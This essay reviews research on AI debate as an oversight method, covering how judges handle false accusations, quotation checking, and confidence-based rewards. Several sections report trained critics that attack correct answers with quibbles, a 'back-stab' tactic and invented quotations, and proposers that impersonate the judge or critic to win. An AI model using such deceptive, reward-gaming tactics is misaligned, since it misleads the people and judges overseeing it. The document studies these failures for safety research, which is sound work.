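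The corrections themselves are a closer match, because the plain correction named one false statement, as a specific accusation does. It did not significantly reduce students' reliance on that statement, but it worked much better when it added that the passengers were college hockey players. By analogy, Bob should say that Alice's quotation is misleading and also supply the missing words, "during the school holidays", so that the judge can replace the false impression with them.

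Even then, the impression may linger. In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues combined the specific warning with the correction that identified the passengers as hockey players. References to elderly passengers fell to an average of 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students still made at least one.

### Accusations of misquoting in human debates

The debates Michael and colleagues published include both general and specific accusations. In one they selected at random, a debater defending the wrong answer used the opening statement to tell the judge to be "super skeptical" of the opponent's quotations because they probably lacked context. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so the accuser had not yet seen any quotations. The judge did not mention the accusation, noted that the opponent had at least made an argument, and eventually chose the right answer.

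In another randomly selected debate, about who owned an asteroid, one debater quoted a character's explanation of the law. The opponent replied that the character was lying, and that the first debater was lying too by denying that she had a motive. The first debater pointed out that none of the opponent's quotations supported its claim that the character's grandfather had bought the asteroid. The judge could check this just by reading the debate. The judge asked the opponent for evidence, got none, and chose the right answer with 99% confidence.

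A third debate, which the researchers picked to illustrate lying by a debater with the right answer, went less well. The question was whether an officer named Perat had manipulated a woman named Evelyn or had trusted her because she fooled him. The debater with the wrong answer quoted a line saying that Perat never took his telepathic probe from her mind. The debater with the right answer objected that the quotation was out of context and supplied the words that followed, which said the probe was not hard to elude. After that speech, the judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 35% to 75%.

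The judge then noted that both debaters were accusing each other of lying, and asked for another round with evidence based on line numbers. This is how supporters of checking would want a judge to respond. But the debater with the right answer had also claimed that a woman other than Evelyn had shot Evelyn's father. This was false, and the debater could not quote anything that placed another woman at the scene. The judge ended up 99% confident in the wrong answer.

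In this debate, the judge caught and punished a real lie, but the debater who told it was still right about the question. A similar problem arose in a debate about the story *Jupiter's Joke*. The judge saw from the position numbers that a quotation came too early in the story to show what its debater claimed, and called the debater disingenuous. The judge's verdict was wrong, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the honest debater having misread part of the story.

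Such cases seem to have been rare. The percentages in the error analysis of human debates correspond to 24 wrong verdicts. In two of them, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. More often, the honest debater failed to present important evidence (11 debates) or the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater (nine). A debate could have more than one of these problems.

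In eight of the 24, the judge also stopped too soon, either after the opening statements or immediately after switching sides. A judge who stops after the opening statements has not seen either debater respond to the other. An accused debater can correct a false accusation only if the judge waits for the answer, so Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations.

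### Checking quotations automatically

Software can check some claims that debaters would otherwise have to challenge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. With this system, a debater does not need to accuse its opponent of inventing a quotation, and gains little by doing so falsely.

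Human judges were right in 88% of these debates, compared with 78% of consultancies. AI judges were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. Both formats used the quotation checker, so the checker alone cannot explain why debate did better, but it gave the debaters shared evidence to argue about.

Khan and colleagues also made some debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This fits the hope that manipulation is easier to expose than to hide when both sides are skilled, at least for questions a judge can settle with quotations from a text.

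However, a program that looks for exact matches cannot detect a quotation that stops too early. It would mark Alice's "average journeys fell by five minutes" as verified because the report contains those words. A judge who treated the mark as a general endorsement might even be less willing to listen when Bob points out how the sentence ends.

### Manipulation that leaves nothing to look up

Critics can accept that checking works for trimmed quotations but doubt that it works for manipulation in general. Alice might call a saving of one minute "a transformation", describe the bus lane's opponents as people who dislike change, or spend most of her speech on the one street where traffic improved. The judge can confirm that she did these things, but can't consult a source to find out whether she misled anyone by doing them.

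The error analysis by Michael and colleagues suggests that this kind of influence is common. In seven of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, the dishonest debater had exploited the judge's mistaken intuition. In two, rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge. An opponent could warn the judge about either tactic, but would often have no passage to point to.

Selective emphasis is easier to challenge, because the accuser can sometimes show what the other side left out. Bob can list the eleven streets where traffic got worse. The judge must then decide whether those streets matter, which requires judging the whole case. A dishonest debater can also make this complaint about a fair selection of facts, since every short argument leaves something out.

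Some arguments contain a false step that nobody can locate. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in which dishonest debaters made long arguments with many parts. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which part contained the mistake. An honest debater could then make only a true but general accusation. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their own debates, which were shorter and stayed close to a text.

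### When a few checks are worse than none

Even when there is something to look up, a judge may check the wrong thing or misunderstand the result. A researcher tested limited checking in 2026 using three invented worlds, each described in about a page. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, debated each of 106 questions about the worlds three times, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

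The debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge could not. After reading the debate, the judge could ask a separate model, the oracle, whether the description supported a statement. The oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, by the number of questions the judge could ask.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
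| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five checks than with none. The increase was clearest for the larger judge, which gave about six wrong verdicts in 318 debates with no checks and about 30 with two. Some of the smaller judge's increases could be chance. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but the researcher ran only 39 such debates, too few to show that 20 checks are better than none.

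The researcher looked at debates that a judge had got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of the errors. The first was the oracle returning "no" when the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, which happened in about 60% of the larger judge's cases. In one debate, the judge checked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the oracle should have returned "not addressed".

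About 80% of the smaller judge's cases had a different cause. The judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better argument, although the statement was irrelevant. The researcher regards the oracle's errors as mainly a flaw in the experiment's design, and notes that the larger judge was already less prone to being swayed by irrelevant true statements. But people also misread fact-checks and trust speakers because of true statements that prove nothing, so the problem may not disappear with more capable judges.

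The judges in this experiment chose for themselves what to check. Specific accusations might have helped, because an honest debater could have directed the judge to a statement that mattered. But a dishonest debater could have used them to draw attention to a small overstatement in an honest speech, such as "without dispute".

The earlier calculation, in which a confirmed accusation had a likelihood ratio of 19, did not allow for this. Suppose that Alice makes 20 accurate statements, and that a check has a 5% chance of wrongly counting against each one. The chance that at least one fails is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If Bob can predict which one, he can make a false accusation that survives the check in 64% of debates against an honest opponent. Even if his accusations against dishonest opponents always survive, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. The judge would need to ask both whether Bob is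 right about the statement and how much of Alice's case depends on it.

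## Whether AI judges discount false accusations or believe them

A specific accusation helps only if the judge checks it. If debaters make accusations constantly, the cry-wolf view predicts that judges will stop reacting to them, while the checking view predicts that judges will reject the false ones and act on the true ones. A judge could also keep believing false accusations no matter how common they become.

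Weak AI judges often believed false accusations in training experiments published in 2026, where critics learned to attack correct answers. Judges with more room to reason resisted these attacks better, and a weak judge became more reliable when the accused could reply. The critics mostly attacked the opponent's answer rather than the opponent's honesty, so this is indirect evidence about accusations of manipulation.

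### A critic that learned to attack correct answers

One team trained two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, to debate competition mathematics problems as proposer and critic before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic then had the last word. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected the proposer's solution, even if the solution was correct.

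The team measured how often the proposer's solutions to problems kept out of training were correct, how often the judge's verdict was right, and how often the judge rejected a correct solution. They also trained proposers without a critic, rewarding some based on the judge's verdict and others based on whether their solution matched the known answer.

About 50 steps into training with the longer version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The team read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. For example, it would call a correct solution incomplete or not good enough to count as a proof.

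In the longer version, the critic also learned a strategy the team calls "back-stab". It agreed in its opening message that the solution looked correct, then said in its final message that the solution was wrong. The proposer had to reply before the final message, so it had nothing to rebut.

The team repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, which could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training. This judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

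The published results come from one training run for each setup, and the team put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the version without a critic. The fall in the judge's accuracy also does not prove that it got worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The critic may have made the judge more likely to reject any solution, which would be a change in response bias. Suppose that 90% of solutions are correct, and that the judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If harsh criticism lowers those rates to 60% and 5%, the judge's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 63.5%, but d′, which measures its ability to tell the two apart, stays at 1.90.

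### Why the solutions still improved

The proposer's solutions became more accurate throughout training, even as the judge rejected more of the correct ones. With the weaker judge, proposers trained through debate ended up more accurate than those trained on the judge's verdict alone, but less accurate than those trained on the known answers.

This is possible because training compared the proposer's attempts with each other. For each problem, the team ran eight debates and rewarded each solution by how far its score was above or below the average of the eight. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 75% of wrong ones, and that after the critic learns to condemn everything, it accepts 20% and 5%. Correct solutions still score 15 percentage points higher on average, so training favors them about as strongly as before.

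The incentive disappears if the judge rejects nearly everything. A judge that accepts only 2% of correct solutions can accept them at most two percentage points more often than wrong ones, and chance differences between verdicts would hide most of the useful signal.

False accusations may therefore do less harm to the model's answers than to the judge's verdicts. The team suggests that this could be acceptable if developers only want a model that gives good answers, since they can use the trained proposer without a debate. It would be less acceptable to someone who needs the verdict itself, for example to decide whether to trust a particular answer. The same model also plays both roles in this kind of training, so it learns to make persuasive false criticisms while it learns mathematics.

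### A judge that stayed reliable for longer

In 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues had better results with a critic. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the other model could before training.

The researchers compared three formats. In the simplest, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the next, it also read a criticism. In the longest, the proposer replied to the criticism before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

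Each run limited criticisms and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words, and a debater that went over the limit lost some of its reward. This stopped the critic from winning by length alone, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

To measure the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects, the coefficient is:

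(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge trusts proposers too much and accepts 66 of the correct solutions and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Another trusts critics too much and accepts 35 of the correct solutions and 3 of the wrong ones. Their accuracies are 76% and 62%, but their coefficients are almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.38. A falling coefficient therefore shows that a judge has become less reliable, but not whether it has started to trust proposers or critics too much.

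Without a critic, the judge's reliability fell steadily during training. The proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. In one published solution to a problem about a pile of letters, it wrote that Bob, the name used for the critic in these experiments, could not find any flaws. No critic had taken part, and the judge accepted the wrong answer. This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%.

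The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more in practice because developers could not tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

The critic still became more hostile. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguities in the wording of problems. The judge worked through the solution and the criticism step by step, and quibbles seldom won a majority of its votes.

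In one published debate, the judge rejected a false accusation of error. The problem asked when three expressions form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The proposer correctly found two solutions. The critic claimed that the proposer had made an "outcome-changing error" in handling a first term of zero. The judge worked through that case, agreed that it should be excluded, and ruled in the proposer's favour.

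This judge considered the critic's claim without taking its word for it. In another published debate, the critic pointed out that the proposer's minimum relied on a value that the variables could not reach, and the judge checked this and agreed. People who hold the checking view hope judges will behave this way, and the judge kept doing so even though the critic had stopped conceding.

It is unclear why this judge held up better than the judges in the Qwen experiment. The last word alone cannot explain this, because the critic also spoke last in the format without a reply. The DeepMind critics had much stricter word limits, and the experiments used different models and problems. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, while their own model had more to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions.

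### Invented quotations and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most of the problems for itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

Against this judge, the critic learned to routinely invent quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and it added bold text and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were almost always about copying mistakes. Kenton and colleagues report that the critic easily swayed this judge, whose reliability fell much faster than that of the judge that could reason.

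These accusations were specific, and the judge had both the problem and the proposer's solution, so it could have searched them for the supposed quotation. Being able to check an accusation offers no protection if the judge doesn't do it. A specific accusation may even be more persuasive than a general one, because an exact quotation looks like evidence.

The judge's instructions included a warning that the critic had orders to look for flaws even in correct solutions, and a direction to ignore persuasive language. A person given that warning might discount every criticism from the start, but the weakened judge still believed the flaws the critic invented.

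Kenton and colleagues do not report how often the critic invented quotations or how often this succeeded. Their description comes from a partly automated reading of the debates, and none of the transcripts they published shows the judge believing an invented quotation. That false accusations fooled the judge is therefore less certain than the measured fall in the judge's reliability.

### Why telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect

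Kenton and colleagues usually told the critic that it was an "Honest Broker" and should confirm correct solutions, mention only mistakes that changed the answer, and never mislead the judge. In some runs, they instead told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct. By the end of training, both sets of instructions had produced the same quibbling, adversarial critic.

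The reward explains why. If the proposer's solution is correct and the critic confirms it, all eight of the judge's votes will probably go to the proposer, and the critic gets nothing. If the critic instead raises a quibble that wins one vote, it gets 0.125. The reward doesn't penalise misleading quibbles, so training makes quibbles more common and concessions rarer, and the model learns to ignore its instructions.

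The reward could also override instructions to be dishonest. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. It followed the instruction at first, and once wrote in text visible to the judge that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, because that was an easier way to win.

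Critics with dishonest instructions did not improve in this way when the judge was weak. They kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing them. The proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic, but the judge was less reliable. Training thus corrected the proposer's dishonesty, because a correct solution was its best way to win, but not the critic's, because the judge accepted its invented errors.

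Training a critic to persuade a judge of the truth is also hard. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, using known answers. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when rewarded for that directly. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent, or too unlikely to change its initial judgement. A judge can evidently be hard to persuade with true criticism and still accept false criticism written to exploit its weaknesses.

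### What changed when the proposer could reply

The weakened judge did better when the proposer could reply to the critic. Its reliability started lower than that of the stronger judge, which could reason but saw no reply, and fell about as slowly. The proposer was also nearly as accurate as with the stronger judge. In early trials with the stronger judge, allowing a reply had made no difference, probably because that judge was already reliable enough without one.

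The proposer also learned to use bold text and capitals in its replies, and it wrote accusingly about the critic. In one published debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a calculation but named no mistake in it. The proposer replied that the critic had misrepresented the argument, explained why the calculation was standard, and called the criticism "baseless". The judge found no valid challenge to the solution and correctly ruled for the proposer.

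These debates are the closest any of the 2026 training experiments came to mutual accusation. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge went back to the mathematical details, as the stronger judge had done, and gave better verdicts than it did without a reply. It did not show blanket distrust, which would have made it doubt the proposer's correct steps along with the critic's invented claims.

But the reply usually defended the mathematics as well as making an accusation, and it could alert the judge to a quotation that the proposer had never written. The experiment does not separate these effects from that of the accusation, so the judge may have improved despite the hostile language. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative reason for optimism about longer debates, though they had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

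### Checking a criticism or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues examined more closely how judges respond to criticism. They tested five combinations of debaters and judges on programming problems and on logic puzzles in which a model must work out a pattern from examples. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything scores badly, even if most answers are correct. They also had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the judges' explanations for signs of real checking, such as running through the program with a new input. The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. Each range covers a full and a shortened version of the format.

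| Debaters / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
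| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

A critic did not help the last two judges and seems to have replaced their own checking. gpt-oss-20B usually tested the answer itself when it had only the proposer's side, but mostly summarised what the debaters had said when it could also read a critic's opinion.

The three judges that gained from debate had critics more accurate than themselves, while the other two judges' critics had little or no advantage in accuracy, so it isn't clear how much a judge would gain from checking a critic no more accurate than itself. Upgrading the Qwen3.5-35B judge to the same model as its debaters cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the better judge needed less help.

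The checking rates are estimates, because one AI model reviewed the explanations, no person confirmed its classifications, and each rate is based on 51 to 89 verdicts. Even so, the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger than sampling error would explain.

One programming debate gives an example of useful checking. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs from the problem and accepted a faulty program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the program allowed totals too small for any tree to have. The judge then made up a three-point example, found that the total came out as 5 instead of 3, and rejected the program.

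By contrast, the gpt-oss judge rejected a different true criticism, that a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of tests in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for zero. There was no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judge dismissed a valid warning without having seen any earlier false alarms, so this was not a cry-wolf effect. It only appeared to check the warning, which could lead it to dismiss a true accusation in one debate and believe a false one in the next.

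Telling judges to check does not reliably solve this. The usual instructions in these experiments told the judge to test the answer independently and distrust the proposer's defence of it. When Elasky and colleagues removed those parts, Qwen3.5-35B became about eight points better in consultancies and barely changed in debates. In some cases, those instructions had led it to invent bugs that no debater had mentioned. But gpt-oss-20B became 5.5 points worse in debates without them, partly because it more often failed to put its verdict in the required format.

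### How often untrained critics made false objections

In these experiments, the critics had not learned from thousands of debates what would persuade the judge. They could also agree with the proposer, and in the programming debates they were told they would lose if they objected to an answer the judge found correct.

Such critics rarely objected to correct answers. Elasky and colleagues report that fabricated objections made up 0.8% to 1.7% of the critics' decisions on logic puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. The table below, calculated from their results, shows how often each critic objected to wrong and to correct answers.

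| Critic | Objected to wrong answers | Objected to correct answers | Objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 33% |

An objection from any of these critics was good evidence that the answer was wrong, and a judge who believed them would usually have been right. The likelihood ratio ranged from about 4 for Qwen3.5-35B to about 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the Gemini figure depends on a single false objection.

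False objections were more common on code because they were easier to make convincing. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program line by line but left out a step that updated one of the counts, and concluded that the program printed the wrong answer. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace. A judge that cannot run the program has to work through the trace to notice the mistake.

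In all five combinations, the share of answers that judges wrongly rejected was not noticeably larger in debates than in consultancies. With or without a critic, judges more often accepted a wrong answer than rejected a correct one. In the gpt-oss debates, for example, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 13.5% of cases and rejected a correct one in 3.4%. These judges were credulous too, but mostly towards the proposer, often when the critic had also missed the mistake.

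Replies from the proposer changed few verdicts for most judges, except Qwen3-4B, the smallest. After reading the later speeches, it switched from rejecting to accepting 104 answers and from accepting to rejecting 28. It rejected fewer correct answers (7.5% of all cases, down from 11.4%) but accepted more wrong ones (14.9%, up from 11.1%). Letting the proposer reply can therefore undo the effect of a false accusation, but it can also lead a judge like this to accept more wrong answers.

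### What optimising the critic adds

Critics can thus be quite honest when they know nothing about how to persuade a particular judge, but critics trained to win often are not. The critics studied by Gould and colleagues (2026) fall between these two kinds. According to Kenton and colleagues, Gould's team imitated training by generating several versions of each message and keeping the one that did best. Adding a critic made verdicts more accurate, but selecting the critic's most successful messages improved accuracy little further.

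Elasky and colleagues likewise found that nearly all the benefit comes from the critic's first message. If a plain, independent criticism provides most of the value, developers may gain little by making critics more persuasive, and doing so risks teaching the critics to bluff.

Kenton and colleagues found some evidence against that conclusion. In their early trials, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was either no better than having no critic or worse. An untrained critic may fall behind once the proposer has learned to write more convincing wrong answers. Selecting the best of several messages can also find only tactics that the model already uses occasionally. Training can gradually teach a critic tactics that it would almost never have used at the start, so Gould and colleagues' method might not reveal something like the back-stab.

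### Why a frozen judge tends to believe accusations

In all these experiments the judge was frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, never changed. It also saw each debate separately. In the Qwen experiment, each training step included 512 debates, so the judge had ruled on about 25,000 of them before its accuracy fell sharply. It evaluated each false criticism with no memory of what the critic had said in earlier debates.

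Such a judge cannot develop a cry-wolf effect from experience, because the effect depends on memory and feedback. The debaters, meanwhile, learn from every verdict, so if a certain kind of false accusation persuades the judge, training makes it more common.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can become. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. Early in training, the critic objects to 70% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones, so an objection should raise the probability that the solution is wrong from 20% to 78%. Later, the critic objects to every wrong solution and 90% of correct ones, so an objection should raise that probability only to 22%. A judge that still treats each objection as if it came from the early critic will be far too suspicious of correct solutions.

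This is credulity, the opposite of the error the cry-wolf view predicts. The judge fails to discount accusations that have become almost worthless. It doubts the proposer because it trusts the critic, so it is not distrustful of both debaters.

AI judges tend to believe false accusations, but not always. The DeepMind judge that could reason rejected most quibbles because it could do the mathematics, even though it remembered no earlier debates. The judges most at risk are those that can neither solve the problem nor check the accusation. A person supervising a much more capable AI system is in the same position.

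### Judges that learn from many debates

Developers could retrain the judge during debate training, for example on human verdicts or on problems with known answers. If the training data included enough debates in which harsh criticism accompanied correct solutions, the judge should learn to give such criticism less weight. This cry-wolf effect would be useful at first.

The effect of retraining the judge would depend on when it happened. The DeepMind critic often conceded early in training, so its objections were probably informative then. A judge retrained on those debates would learn to trust objections shortly before the critic began to object to nearly every solution. Retraining on later debates might instead teach the judge to ignore the critic completely, even when it had found a real mistake. The judge would need to learn which kinds of objection tend to be true, and the critic could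 respond by making its false objections look more like those.

Retraining also depends on good labels. Developers can check answers to mathematics problems against known solutions, but for the tasks where they most want to use debate, they may have only the opinions of people who read the same debates. If those people believed the same false accusations as the judge, retraining on their opinions would teach the judge to keep believing such accusations.

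Giving the judge a record of the critic's past objections would take less work than retraining it. The DeepMind judge was told that the critic had been instructed to find flaws, but not that it had stopped conceding or how often its objections had proved false. A judge with this information could work out how much an objection should count, if it could reason about the record. The weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict, might not have been able to do so.

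Unlike a frozen model, a person who judges many debates can remember earlier ones without a formal record. After a critic has called twenty solutions hopelessly incomplete, most people would notice the pattern and take the phrase less seriously, perhaps before learning whether any of the solutions were correct. That could protect them from fabrications like those that fooled the weakened judge, but it could also make them skip an objection that deserved attention. The findings on frozen judges are therefore weak evidence about whether repeated false accusations would lead human judges to ignore true ones.

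None of these experiments varied how often debaters made accusations while keeping everything else the same. In the training experiments, the critic's objections became more frequent, harsher and less accurate at the same time, while the proposer also changed. Elasky and colleagues compared debates that had a critic with consultancies that had none, but not critics that accused rarely with critics that accused constantly. The results show that weak judges can believe false criticism even when it is common, but not whether increasing only the number of accusations would make a judge believe each one less or more.

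## Whether equal doubt about both sides changes the verdict

When mutual accusations make the judge trust Alice and Bob equally little, the verdict is certain to stay the same only if the judge is choosing between two answers, starts with no leaning towards either, and discounts every argument by the same proportion. Under those conditions the stronger case still wins, but the judge is less confident in the verdict, which matters if confidence feeds into training.

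### A model of equal doubt

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. For a judge who has heard a debate:

log-odds of the true answer = prior log-odds + k × net force of the arguments

The net force of the arguments is positive when they favour the true answer. The weight k is 1 if the judge takes the arguments at full strength and 0 if the judge disregards them. The experiments on general warnings suggest that mutual accusation might lower k.

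| Prior log-odds | Net force of the arguments | Belief in the true answer, k = 1 | Belief in the true answer, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | 82% | 68% |
| −1 | +1.5 | 62% | 44% |
| +1 | −1.5 | 38% | 56% |

Suppose the bus lane did shorten journeys. A judge with no prior opinion sides with Alice at either weight, but is less sure at half weight. A judge who began by doubting bus lanes sides with her at full weight, but with Bob once k is halved. This judge's verdict flips when k falls below 0.67 (1 divided by 1.5).

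In this model, discounting the arguments is therefore the same as relying more on prior belief. A judge who halves the weight of the arguments moves halfway back to the prior in log-odds, without deciding to trust the prior more. Ignoring the accusations doesn't have this effect, because it leaves k at 1.

The last row of the table shows that equal doubt can also help, by protecting a correct first opinion from misleading arguments.

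In the human debates run by Carro and colleagues, 41.3% of answers were right before the debate and 57.6% were right after it. Treating these shares as probabilities and halving the shift in log-odds would leave 49% right. Most of the loss would fall on people who began with the wrong general belief, whose share of right answers after the debate would be 31% instead of 44%. For those who began with the right belief, it would be 66% instead of 70%. This is only arithmetic, since the experiment did not vary how much people trusted the debaters.

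### When an even prior is not enough

A group of judges can be neutral on average even if most of its members lean one way. Suppose their prior log-odds follow a normal curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the net force of the arguments is again +1.5. If the judges give the arguments full weight, 93% reach the right verdict. Halving that weight lowers the share to 77%, because more of the judges who leaned the wrong way stay there.

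Equal distrust of two debaters can also weaken one case more than the other. Suppose Alice's case has a force of 2.5 and consists entirely of her own summaries, while Bob's has a force of 1.5 and consists entirely of verified quotations. A judge with no leaning gives Alice's answer a 73% chance. If the judge then halves the weight of everything that depends on a debater's word, Alice's case drops to 1.25 and Bob's stays at 1.5. Alice's answer now has a 44% chance, so the verdict flips even though the judge distrusts both debaters equally.

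Equal doubt about both debaters could favor either the true answer or the false one. An honest debater can often quote more supporting evidence than a dishonest one, and would then lose less credibility from general distrust. But distrust could hurt the honest debater more when the true answer depends on long reasoning that no single quotation establishes, as some do, since the false answer may rest on a genuine line taken out of context.

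### When the judge rules on one answer or can abstain

A judge choosing between two answers should pick Alice's if it seems even slightly more likely to be correct. When the judge rules on a single proposed answer, 50% is not always a sensible threshold. Someone checking a program for a hospital might accept it only if they are at least 75% sure that it works, and preferably surer.

Suppose the judge starts undecided about the program, needs to be quite sure before accepting it, and hears arguments that favour it by 1.5. If the judge gives the arguments full weight, the judge is 82% sure of the program and accepts it. At half weight, the judge is 68% sure and rejects it. A demanding threshold therefore has the same effect as a prior belief that the answer is wrong, and equal doubt about both debaters helps the critic. If the judge instead accepts anything not clearly shown to be faulty, that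 doubt helps the proposer.

Debate designers can specify who should benefit from some kinds of doubt. Under the instructions for the programming debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer should not lose for a reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem. This rule covers doubt about what the problem means, but not what a judge should do after losing trust in both debaters.

If the judge can abstain, it doesn't have to give a verdict on weak evidence, but general doubt becomes more useful to a losing debater. Suppose the judge has no leaning and gives a verdict only when it is at least 75% sure of one side. Suppose also that, across many debates, the net force of the arguments averages +1, with a standard deviation of 1.

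| Weight given to the arguments | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 46% | 2% | 52% |
| k = 0.5 | 12% | 0.1% | 88% |

The judge makes almost no mistakes at half weight, but seldom reaches a verdict. If an abstention counts as a draw, a debater with the weaker case can turn a likely loss into half a win by making the judge distrust both sides. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early experiments and did no better than when they trained without a critic, but they did not test whether doubt was the reason.

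Abstaining is valuable only if judges are less confident when they are wrong. Debate may help with this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy but only 9.9% after debate. Among sceptics who stayed right, confidence rose more after debate (16.7%) than after consultancy (10.4%).

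### When confidence is the training reward

Developers can train a model on how sure the judge is instead of on the verdict alone. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a method without debate in which the reward includes a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from a right-or-wrong score, but a graded score can still favour the better attempts. In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, doubt that changed only some of the judge's eight votes also changed the reward.

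Suppose each debater's reward is the probability that the undecided judge from the first model gives to their answer. At full weight, the honest debater receives 0.82 and the dishonest one 0.18, a gap of 0.64. At half weight, they receive 0.68 and 0.32, a gap of 0.36. The honest debater still wins, but the training incentive for honesty is weaker.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose a developer compares n honest and n dishonest performances whose rewards vary with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a true gap g to equal z standard errors, the developer needs

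n = 2z²σ² / g²

performances of each kind. With σ at 0.5 and z at 2, a gap of 0.2 requires 50 of each and a gap of 0.1 requires 200. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples, provided the noise stays the same.

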